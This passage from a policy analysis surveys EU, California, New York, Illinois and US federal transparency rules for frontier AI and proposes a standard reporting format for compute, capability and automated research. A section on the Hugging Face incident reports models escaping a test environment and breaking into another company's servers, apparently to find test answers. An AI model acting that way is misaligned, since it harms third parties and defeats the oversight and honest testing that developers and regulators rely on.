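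The AI Act's duties depend on how much compute a developer used to train a model. Under guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, images or video. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, as Rijo explains. The Commission can also add models below the threshold to this category case by case, based on their capabilities, according to Third Way's *what are frontier ai models*. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

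The figures that trackers want are in the technical documentation, where the Act requires developers to record the number of parameters, the amount of training data, the training compute, the training time and the known or estimated energy use. An official could use these figures to estimate compute by counting operations, then compare the result with the developer's own total. But developers hand over the documentation only when the EU's AI Office or a national authority asks for it, and officials must keep it confidential.

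The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of the models with systemic risk. A complete list would help trackers even without any figures, because it would show which closed models had probably crossed 10^25 FLOP.

The Act makes developers publish only one document about a model's inputs, a summary of its training data. In the Commission's template, developers report the amount of text in one of three bands: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is 10,000 times the bottom. DeepSeek-V4, with 33 trillion tokens, would be in the same band as a model trained on 100 trillion. Developers can choose to give a more exact figure, but outsiders can't count on getting one precise enough to estimate compute.

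The largest developers were slow to publish even this much. Blankvoort and colleagues reviewed five early summaries. The one for the Swiss model Apertus got top marks and Hugging Face's for SmolLM also passed, but Microsoft's for Phi failed. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none by March 2026, seven months after the duty began. Some companies had included a paragraph or two on training data in other documents, which Blankvoort and colleagues consider far short of what the law requires. They suspect that companies were taking advantage of the year between August 2025, when the duty began, and August 2026, when the Commission could start enforcing it.

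OpenAI has since published a summary for GPT-6 Astra. The model's system card dates from September 2026, the month after the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin, which fits that explanation. A missing summary isn't always a violation, since developers have until August 2027 to publish one for models already on the market in August 2025.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that it also applies to those that have started training one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as large developers and have extra duties.

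SB 53 counts later training towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for RL. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26, so SB 53 covers the model. The same rule applies when a developer fine-tunes one of its older models. As RL takes up more of the compute, more models should cross the threshold this way.

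A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it offers a covered model to anyone outside the company. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists what the report has to contain:

- the developer's website and a way to contact the company
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports and the types of output it produces
- its intended uses and any restrictions on using it

Large developers must also report their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

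The release date is the only basic item that is of much use for tracking trends. The law doesn't require developers to report training compute, parameter counts, training tokens or benchmark scores. The risk assessments may include test results, but each company chooses its own tests, so the results can be hard to compare between developers or over time.

Large developers must also publish a safety framework and review it every year. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it uses and how it protects the model's weights. Outsiders can use the framework to hold the company to its promises, but it doesn't have to include measurements of any particular model.

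SB 53 covers unreleased models, but the public sees little of what developers report about them. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead* describes these summaries as confidential. The office could therefore learn of a risk from a new model months before the public knows the model exists.

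Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with combined, anonymous information about these incidents. The public will then have at least one official series to follow, although it will track harm and near misses rather than compute or capability.

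### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models provided an early test of the incident rule in 2026. According to HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach*, the company was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, apparently to find the test answers. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

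IT之家 reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish attributes the state's answer to the compute threshold. If he is right, OpenAI trained the models responsible with no more than 10^26 FLOP, which would be a rare clue to the company's training compute. But McCandlish works for a competitor, and the type of harm could also explain the answer. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that a loss of control is a critical incident if it results in death or bodily injury. A break-in that harms only computers wouldn't qualify on that ground, whatever the model's size. It could still qualify on other grounds, such as the model using deception to get around its developer's safety controls, so the definition is open to some dispute.

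The two explanations call for different remedies. Lowering the compute threshold would cover more models, but if the definition of an incident remained too narrow, a model could still break into another company's servers without triggering a report. An expert panel convened by California Governor Gavin Newsom recommended in November that the state expand incident reporting and shorten the 15-day deadline to 48 hours, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

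### Who checks the reports?

A developer that breaks SB 53 faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, including for materially false statements about compliance. For a company with billions in revenue, damage to its reputation may matter more than the fine. The state also has to discover a violation before it can impose a fine, which is hard if it relies on information from the developer.

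*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review written a year after SB 53 passed, describes how the law is meant to work. Companies know the most about their models, so they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies then check their claims. The review calls the law a critical first step but concludes that California needs to get better at evaluating models and make sure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. Basic choices are still open, such as which companies the policy should cover and how much detail frameworks should contain. Two of the review's authors have since joined the Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic, which both have a direct interest in how the law develops.

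Outside checking of developers' reports is still at an early stage. In September 2026 California enacted two laws on outside assessment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess the safety of AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* reports that the state has until May 2027 to publish the application criteria for assessors and until December 2027 to complete key work on the register. Newsom also asked experts whether SB 53's transparency reports should need outside verification, which the law doesn't yet require. For now, readers have to trust the developers, much as they do with the answers in the Foundation Model Transparency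 Index.

### What two system cards contain

SB 53 lets a developer include its transparency report in a system card, so these cards are where to look for information the law has added. Anthropic's cards for Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 5.5 both give outsiders useful capability figures, but neither gives the training compute.

According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the Mythos Preview card introduced Anthropic's version of the index, which uses both internal and external benchmarks. Readers could see that Mythos Preview was far ahead of earlier Claude models, but they couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from extra compute. The card mentions that external reviewers received more detail. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found no reliable compute estimates for recent models, so it used a guess by Ryan Greenblatt, who put Mythos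 at around 10^27 FLOP based on Anthropic's total computing capacity.

That figure is ten times California's threshold, though Anthropic's later statement about its compute is a reason to doubt it.

The Opus 5.5 card includes a figure on the pace of Anthropic's progress, which thezvi reports as a speedup of at least 1.5 times. The Claude Haiku 5.5 card also includes one. Regular figures like these would be valuable to forecasters, especially if Anthropic calculated them the same way each time.

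SB 53 requires neither the index nor the speedup estimate, so Anthropic could legally stop publishing both. Readers also can't tell from the cards whether SB 53 required a report on these models, because that depends on a compute figure the cards leave out.

### California's training data law

AB 2013 took effect on the same day as SB 53 and has no compute threshold. Developers of generative AI that people in California can use must post a general description of their training datasets. The description must include the sources or owners of the data and whether the datasets contain copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also say whether they bought or licensed the data, when it was collected and whether they used synthetic data.

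AB 2013 also requires developers to report the number of data points, but they may give a general range. A data point could be a document, an image or a labelled example, so developers don't have to report the number of tokens. The law is more useful to an author who wants to know whether a company used a certain collection of books than to someone estimating compute.

### What New York and Illinois add

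New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but a shorter deadline, 72 hours, for reporting critical safety incidents. It takes effect in January 2027. New York has already opened registration for large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Officials will be able to see from the register which companies consider themselves covered, which is hard to determine from outside when companies keep their compute secret.

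Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The public will get a redacted summary, and the full report will go to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audits, the transparency reports and the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents start in 2028. A ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk starts in 2027, as do annual disclosures of each company's ownership and contacts.

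The audits should make safety claims more trustworthy, but they will add little to the public record of compute and capability. An auditor could confirm that a company ran every test it promised without publishing any of the scores.

All three state laws apply to any developer whose models people in the state can use, even if the developer is based elsewhere. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* describes the result as close to a national standard. OpenAI endorsed SB 315 and published a voluntary framework designed to meet all three states' requirements. Because these requirements are similar, compliance is cheaper for developers, but a figure that one law doesn't require them to report is usually not required by the others either.

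### The federal government's rules

For a little over a year, the US government had a policy of collecting compute data directly. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies had to describe how they protected the model and its weights and what their safety tests had found.

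Biden's order also covered large computing clusters, including those that had never trained a model above the threshold. The owner of a cluster with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report its location and total computing power. That is the speed of about 100,000 Nvidia H100s working with 16-bit numbers. Officials would have had direct figures for facilities that Epoch AI now has to estimate from satellite images and building permits.

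The reports were meant for the government, so the public would have seen little of them. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finalized it. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025.

Trump's June 2026 order directs agencies to use classified benchmarks to decide which models are "covered frontier models", and it lets developers give the government up to 30 days of access before release, according to AI Central's *The AI Landscape* (2026). The order sets no compute threshold and leaves the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models to cover.

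The arrangement has been less voluntary in practice. Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* that the government told OpenAI in June to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 and approved customers one by one. He notes that officials had no defined standards for what makes a model safe to release. The government now tests some models before release, when outsiders know least about them. The main drawback for trackers is that the benchmarking process is classified.

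In late September 2026, executives of the leading AI companies met Trump in Washington. They endorsed an approach that favours self-regulation over government oversight, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The meeting produced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these steps involves publishing figures on compute or capability, so state laws are still the main source of mandatory public reports in the United States.

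### Does 10^26 FLOP still identify frontier models?

Anthropic's December statement suggests a weakness in the three state laws. If most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, SB 53 required no transparency report for most of them, although some were among the most capable models in the world. The company has other duties, such as having a safety framework, only if it has trained or begun to train at least one model above the threshold. Even then, it can release a smaller model without a report. The public has lost little so far only because Anthropic has voluntarily published system cards.

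Soon after SB 53 passed, Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that better training methods could produce more capable and riskier models below the law's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. It also pointed out that the law wouldn't cover DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must report every year on whether the law's definitions, including the threshold, need updating.

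Algorithmic progress could make any fixed threshold out of date quickly. On Ho and colleagues' estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A model that needed 10^26 FLOP would then need only 10^25 about 15 months later:

**12 × ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 15 months**

The estimate is very uncertain, but even a threefold gain each year would have the same effect in about two years. Spending on compute also keeps growing, so more models cross the threshold. The law can therefore miss an efficient model at the frontier while covering a less efficient one well behind it.

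Anthropic wants to lower the threshold. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that federal rules cover models above 10^25 FLOP if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. He may be right, but outsiders can't check this without the other developers' compute figures.

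The change would raise the number of models covered from 4 to 33, based on Epoch AI's counts from 2025. Developers that sell in the EU already have to compare their training compute with the lower threshold, so they would have little extra calculation to do but more reports to write.

David Sacks, a technology investor and former White House adviser on AI, objects that a 10^25 FLOP threshold would reach far beyond the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that he was responding to a draft bill he said Anthropic had written, and that he warned it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and damage start-ups. His concern is reasonable if compute is the only test, because a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $16 million at the chip prices and utilisation assumed earlier for Claude, less than the start-up Arcee AI spent on Trinity.

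The revenue and research spending tests in Anthropic's June proposal would exempt a company of that size. A bill without those tests would be much harder to defend. Sacks could still be right about the longer term, since fixed dollar thresholds will cover more companies as the industry grows, unless lawmakers adjust them.

A threshold can also be set in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would cover AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at current cloud prices. On the same assumptions, that is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, between the other two thresholds. As chips become cheaper, $100 million buys more operations, so the equivalent FLOP threshold would rise. That would keep small companies exempt, but it would also make it easier to train a highly capable model without exceeding the threshold.

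A threshold of 10^25 would at least make it easier for outsiders to tell when a large developer had to publish a report. Vladimir Nesov's original and revised estimates for Anthropic's later Opus 4 models fall on opposite sides of California's threshold, but both are well above 10^25. The difficult cases would then be smaller models, such as the larger DeepSeek-V4, and DeepSeek published enough about that model for outsiders to estimate its compute.

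## What would a report need to contain for outsiders to follow the trends?

To follow the trends, outsiders would need a standard sheet on each model and a regular report on the company behind it. The sheet would give the model's training compute, test scores and dates. The company report would cover what the public rarely sees, such as unreleased models and research done by AI. Researchers and advocacy groups have proposed most of the necessary fields, but in separate documents written for different readers.

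### A standard form for every model

The most detailed proposal, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), suggests that developers regularly publish a structured report on their models, much as social media companies report on how they moderate content. Google started that practice in 2010 by publishing figures on government requests to remove content or hand over information. By 2021, 88 technology companies had published such reports, but each largely chose its own figures and methods, so readers could seldom compare one report with another.

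Bommasani and colleagues drew six design principles from this history. Good social media reports already follow three of them:

- Centralization: the company puts all the information in one predictable place.
- Structure: the report has set sections that answer specific questions.
- Contextualization: the company explains what a reader has to know to interpret the figures.

Social media companies have generally neglected the others:

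- Independent specification: someone other than the company decides what the report must cover.
- Standardization: all companies use the same form and the same indicators.
- Methodologies: the company explains how it calculated each figure.

Bommasani and colleagues based the contents of a transparency report on the 100 indicators of the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. A developer that withholds a fact would still include the field and, where possible, explain why it is empty. METR did something similar in its assessment of Anthropic, publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bommasani and colleagues also collected examples of good entries from nine developers, covering 82 of the indicators. No major developer had disclosed enough to provide an example for the other 18, which include several on labour and usage.

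The indicators leave out some information a tracker needs, such as a model's release date, which is required for every point on a trend line.

Bommasani and colleagues also counted how many of the indicators appeared in six government policies, as of February 2024.

| Policy | Inputs | Model | Use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 9 | 13 | 8 | 30 |
| US AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (a bill) | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
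| G7 code of conduct (voluntary) | 0 | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Canadian code of conduct (voluntary) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| White House commitments (voluntary) | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| President Biden's executive order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The policies' totals average about 14 indicators, although the paper's text gives the average as 10. Together, the policies covered 43 of the index's 100 indicators. Half of the policies asked for none of the index's information about inputs, where the public record is weakest. The policies also didn't specify how precise a figure had to be, so a developer could often have complied with a vague answer.

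Some later efforts have also left the details open. A bill that Congress was considering in April 2026 would have the Federal Trade Commission decide what developers of the largest models must disclose, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) found that the flexibility of the G7's voluntary reporting framework attracted a wide range of organisations in the first round but had drawbacks. Flexible reporting can make trends harder to track, because companies can describe the same thing in ways that can't be plotted on one chart.

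### Scores and losses that readers can compare

A test score means little without the settings used to produce it. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of Google, which compared its Gemini model with GPT-4 on MMLU. Google prompted Gemini with 32 worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, while GPT-4's score came from a standard prompt with five examples. Even switching the software that runs MMLU has sometimes changed the ranking of models. A report should therefore state the prompt, the tools, the reasoning effort and the number of attempts.

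IT之家 reports that Kaplan wants developers to measure capability after RL, using an index such as the ECI. He would also have them test directly whether a model can evade monitoring, measure how much AI speeds up research, and bring in outside auditors to work inside the company. The capability index and the measurements of research speedup would help trackers most.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki argues for publishing pretraining loss as well, and expects developers to find ways of comparing their base models. Mustafa Suleyman's suggestion of bits per byte would remove the effect of different tokenizers:

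**bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)**

Suppose two companies test their models on the same million bytes of text. The first company's tokenizer splits the text into 250,000 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.80 per token. The second company's tokenizer splits it into 240,000 tokens, and its model has a log-perplexity of 0.82 per token. The second model predicted the text slightly better, at 0.284 bits per byte compared with 0.289 for the first, even though its log-perplexity is higher.

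The companies would also need a common text that none of them had trained on. An outside evaluator could keep the text private and run each company's base model on it, though the companies would have to grant access to models they don't normally share. thezvi thinks comparisons between companies can wait, because what matters most at first is how loss changes within one company's series of models.

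Even within one series, losses alone can be interpreted in different ways. Cotra and Denain ask what additional data would help interpret OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The competing explanations of the 2026 acceleration suggest some answers. Each model's pretraining compute would show whether OpenAI scaled up its runs, as gw believes, or mainly found better methods. Training end dates would show whether shorter release delays made the fall in loss look steeper than it was. Reporting loss in bits per byte would settle the dispute about the tokenizer.

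### How much of the research AI does

*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no systematic reporting on how far AI has automated AI research. Companies also don't systematically report how much compute they use for AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. The last figure would probably be the hardest to produce, since people and AI often develop ideas together.

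Even the share of automated research depends on the definition. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* defines AI R&D automation as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. By that standard, almost all of Anthropic's research might count as automated, but the company's figure of 26% covers only the work that Claude led. A useful report would therefore give the share at each level of automation.

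In October 2026, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft called for mandatory reporting on automated research. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they want companies to report:

- the share of research that AI carries out
- the pace of progress
- how the company divides its research spending
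- how it uses AI in high-stakes research decisions

The co-authors include Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who both signed in a personal capacity. Their point about high-stakes decisions covers influence that a percentage could miss. An AI system that did only 1% of the work could still influence a lot if that 1% included choosing which model to train next.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that developers file confidential reports with the federal government every quarter. The reports would centre on metrics that an auditor can check and would describe how people oversee automated research. Developers would also have to report any material change within four business days, the deadline that American securities rules set for many major corporate events.

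ARI followed this in October with a plan for companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) says the plan would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work. The think tank IFP has also recommended that Congress require companies to be transparent about how they manage the risks of automated research.

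Confidential filings like those in ARI's August proposal could help officials notice an acceleration early, but they would add nothing to public trend lines unless the government later published some of the figures.

### Where the computing power goes

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power. The aim is to make a slowdown in capability research verifiable, but people tracking AI trends could use the same figures even if no one slowed down.

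A company would first log all its computing jobs, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. For research jobs, it would also record the code and datasets. For customers' use, it would record the model, the number of tokens and whether any of the material later fed into training. The company would then convert the hours on different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours, and sort the jobs into categories with a mixture of AI and human review. Dean and Larsen give an example of the result:

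| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the material feeds into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other R&D | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Capabilities R&D includes any research that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. This definition is stricter than the one Anthropic used for its own figure on safety research, so applying it to the same records could give a lower safety share.

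The company might publish a report like this every two weeks. It would explain its methods, give the conversion rates between chips, estimate the error and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. This makes it harder to hide a large project in the wrong category. If 10% of the compute in the sampled category really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of 30 independent draws would pick such a project is:

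**1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96%**

If the misclassified share were only 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. Either way, readers would notice the mistake only if the company described the project honestly, which is one reason Dean and Larsen want a third party to verify the disclosure. They also want companies to publish it where false statements carry a penalty, first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later in financial reports.

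To make trends trackable, a report would need to give the total number of chips as well as the percentages, because a company could keep capabilities R&D at 64% while doubling its number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of 1.19 million H100s at the end of 2025, and 64% of that would be about 760,000. At a third of their peak speed, that many H100s could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in two weeks, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models each needed for their entire training.

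### A specimen report

Different readers need different facts. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) argues that a company should first decide who will read its report and what decisions those readers have to make. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and Allison-Hope is a consultant to it. In 2026, the nonprofit published draft recommendations to help companies choose what to disclose about AI's impacts, risks and opportunities in financial, sustainability and other public reports. The test is whether the information is material, meaning that leaving it out could reasonably be expected to change a reader's decision.

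Allison-Hope and Wallace think benchmark results are useful to researchers and customers but unlikely to mean much to investors or policymakers. A report for investors could therefore meet their standard and still be of little use for tracking capability. But their advice on quality applies to both kinds of report. They want companies to use common formats, keep their methods the same from year to year and publish on a predictable schedule. Anthropic's two different AECI scores for Fable 5 show why consistency matters.

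The table shows an example of a report that would be useful to trackers. The developer, the model and all the figures are invented. The last column is a suggestion about who should see each fact, and some proposals differ on this.

| Field | Specimen entry | Trend it would reveal | Who proposed it | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Pretraining: 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. RL: 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Counts discarded RL attempts but not experiments or failed runs | Growth of compute and the shift towards RL | Bommasani and colleagues; the split is an addition | Public at release |
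| Hardware hours | Pretraining: 25 million H100-hours. RL: 56 million | Size and efficiency of training runs | Dean and Larsen, for the whole company | Regulator at release, public a year later |
| Pretraining loss | 0.27 bits per byte on a shared private text | Progress in pretraining | Pachocki; Suleyman for the unit | Public at release |
| Capability score | ECI 168 (90% interval 165 to 171), public version, high reasoning effort, with code tools | Pace of capability | Kaplan; Bommasani and colleagues for the settings | Public at release |
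| Dates | Pretraining: January 4 to February 25. RL: March 1 to May 18. First internal use: May 21. First use in capabilities research: June 3. Release: September 2 | Delay between training and release | An addition, apart from the release date, which some laws require | Public at release |
| Unreleased models | Best score: ECI 176. Training ended August 20 | Current pace inside the company | Hinton and co-authors, as part of the pace of progress | Regulator at once, public after six months |
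| Division of compute | 64% capabilities R&D, 21% customers, 4% misuse checks, 4% other R&D, 7% idle. Total: 400,000 H100-equivalents | Growth of research compute | Dean and Larsen; the total is an addition | Public every two weeks |
| AI's share of research | AI led 30% and did large parts of another 60% under close direction. None was without people | How fast companies are automating research | Hinton and co-authors, ARI | Shares public each quarter, details of high-stakes decisions to a regulator |

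Outsiders can check the reported compute against the hardware hours. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations an hour, so this developer achieved about 40% of peak speed in pretraining and 10% in RL. Both rates are plausible. If the developer had published only the total of 81 million hours, an outsider who assumed the usual 40% would have estimated about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is twice the true figure and would wrongly put the model above California's threshold.

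Publishing the hours at release would also show competitors how efficiently the company trains, so the specimen gives them to a regulator first. The specimen leaves out the parameter count, token count and data sources for a similar reason. Outsiders would have to trust the compute total for a year, but a regulator could check it immediately.

A regulator could also use the dates to check the report. Pretraining took 25 million chip-hours over 52 days, which implies an average of about 20,000 chips. The regulator could compare that number with the data centre the company says it used. The same kind of check exposed the mismatch between dates and chip-hours in IBM's report.

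Outsiders also need the dates to check companies' promises. In November 2026, Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research meant to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining or will see the actual one. In the specimen, the developer waited 16 days after training ended, which would have satisfied a 14-day rule. An auditor could confirm this with logs like those Dean and Larsen describe, which record when each job ran and which model it used.

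For unreleased models, the six months should run from the end of training. If they ran from release, a developer could keep a model off the chart indefinitely by not releasing it. Six months may be longer than necessary, since Kaplan published an unreleased model's loss within about a month.

The share of research that AI leads seems less sensitive, since Anthropic published its August figure in September. The details of high-stakes decisions could reveal unreleased products or weaknesses in a company's oversight, so in the specimen, only a regulator receives them.

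A single report gives one point on each trend line. If the developer later changes a counting rule, for example by including failed runs in training compute, it should recalculate the earlier figures and publish them alongside the originals. Otherwise readers could mistake the change in counting for an increase in compute.

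## Should such reports be mandatory?

There is a good case for requiring the largest developers to report a short list of figures, such as training compute and key dates, provided that someone outside the company can check them. The case for requiring long written accounts of how a company manages risk is weaker, because companies can meet that requirement with vague text. The laws passed so far mostly require the written accounts.

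### The argument for compulsion

The argument has four premises:

1. People outside the developers make decisions that depend on facts about compute, capability and the pace of progress.
2. Outside estimates can't replace the developers' own figures.
3. A developer that discloses alone bears a cost that its rivals escape.
4. Voluntary disclosure will therefore be patchy and hard to compare.

If all four hold, and a law would do more good than harm, then lawmakers should require reports.

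The first premise is well supported. Lawmakers have written compute thresholds into several laws, and California's Department of Technology must advise every year on whether to change the state's threshold. In a Carnegie review, Ziosi and others describe an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers may lock in ineffective rules if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait. Even Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, while defending the redactions to METR's report, accepted that outsiders need to know how fast AI is improving. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, he wrote that the pace determines how quickly the risks grow, but outsiders struggle to judge it because most research happens inside the companies.

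The second premise is true of some facts and not others. Outsiders overestimated the compute behind several Claude models, in one case probably by a factor of three or more, and they have almost no way to estimate the abilities of a model they have never seen. But Epoch AI's capability scores for OpenAI's o1 and o3 came within about two points of Anthropic's. Mandatory reporting is therefore easier to justify for inputs and unreleased models than for the test scores of models that anyone can pay to use. There is also a historical reason to want companies' internal findings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, notes that tobacco companies hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer.

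The third premise is about incentives. Suppose there are only two developers, and a developer loses 3 points by disclosing. Each disclosure also gives both developers 2 points, through better laws and more public trust. The table uses these invented numbers to show what one developer gains or loses.

| | Rival discloses | Rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Company discloses | +1 | −1 |
| Company stays silent | +2 | 0 |

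Each company does better by staying silent, whatever its rival does, so both stay silent and get 0 points. A law that made both disclose would leave each with 1 point. If disclosure cost less than 2 points, each company would disclose without a law. If it cost more than 4, the law would leave both worse off, although the public might still gain enough to justify it.

Nobody knows the real values, but some developers have acted as if a shared rule suited them. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, and OpenAI endorsed the similar law in Illinois. A less flattering explanation is that both companies already published safety frameworks and system cards, so the laws required little extra work from them.

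In support of the fourth premise, the California legislature found in SB 53 that some developers' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient enough to protect the public (text reproduced in *OmniCompliance-100K*, 2026). California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) added that system cards vary so much in detail that some models can look safer than others only because of how their developers describe them. Scores in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index range from 14 to 95, which supports the same conclusion.

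### Two companies that disclosed anyway

OpenAI's loss figures, which no law required it to publish, are an obvious counter-example to the third premise. Developers usually guard such data as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. OpenAI acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where it stood, but decided that shared safety measures were more urgent. Anthropic, also under no legal obligation, published its own loss curve 12 days later, along with an upper limit on the compute behind most of its 2026 models.

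Disclosure can also benefit the company itself. Anthropic's Dario Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says those companies then take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes the effect but suspects some recruits name a practice to please their new employer.

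So a company can sometimes tolerate the disadvantages of disclosing alone, and the third premise is too strong if it means that no company will ever do so. The episode fits the fourth premise much better. Microsoft's AI chief said that developers' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI gave losses but no compute, while Anthropic gave a compute limit without naming the models it applied to, and either company could stop disclosing at any time.

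Amodei called for a federal transparency standard in June 2025. He argued that companies might become less willing to disclose information as their models grew more powerful, so the law should give them a reason to continue (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*).

Social media companies have had a similar experience, which suggests that public pressure can produce a lot of disclosure for a decade and then fade. Bommasani and colleagues trace the growth of their voluntary transparency reports. Six technology companies published one in 2012 and more than 60 did in 2015, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance had made users suspicious. Advocacy groups kept up the pressure by ranking companies against each other. But new voluntary reporting by major platforms has declined steeply since 2021, and X stopped updating its transparency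 site.

### What happened when Europe made platforms report

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced voluntary reports with mandatory ones. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must publish reports twice a year, undergo audits and share data with researchers. Platforms also send records of their content moderation decisions, such as removing a post, to a public database.

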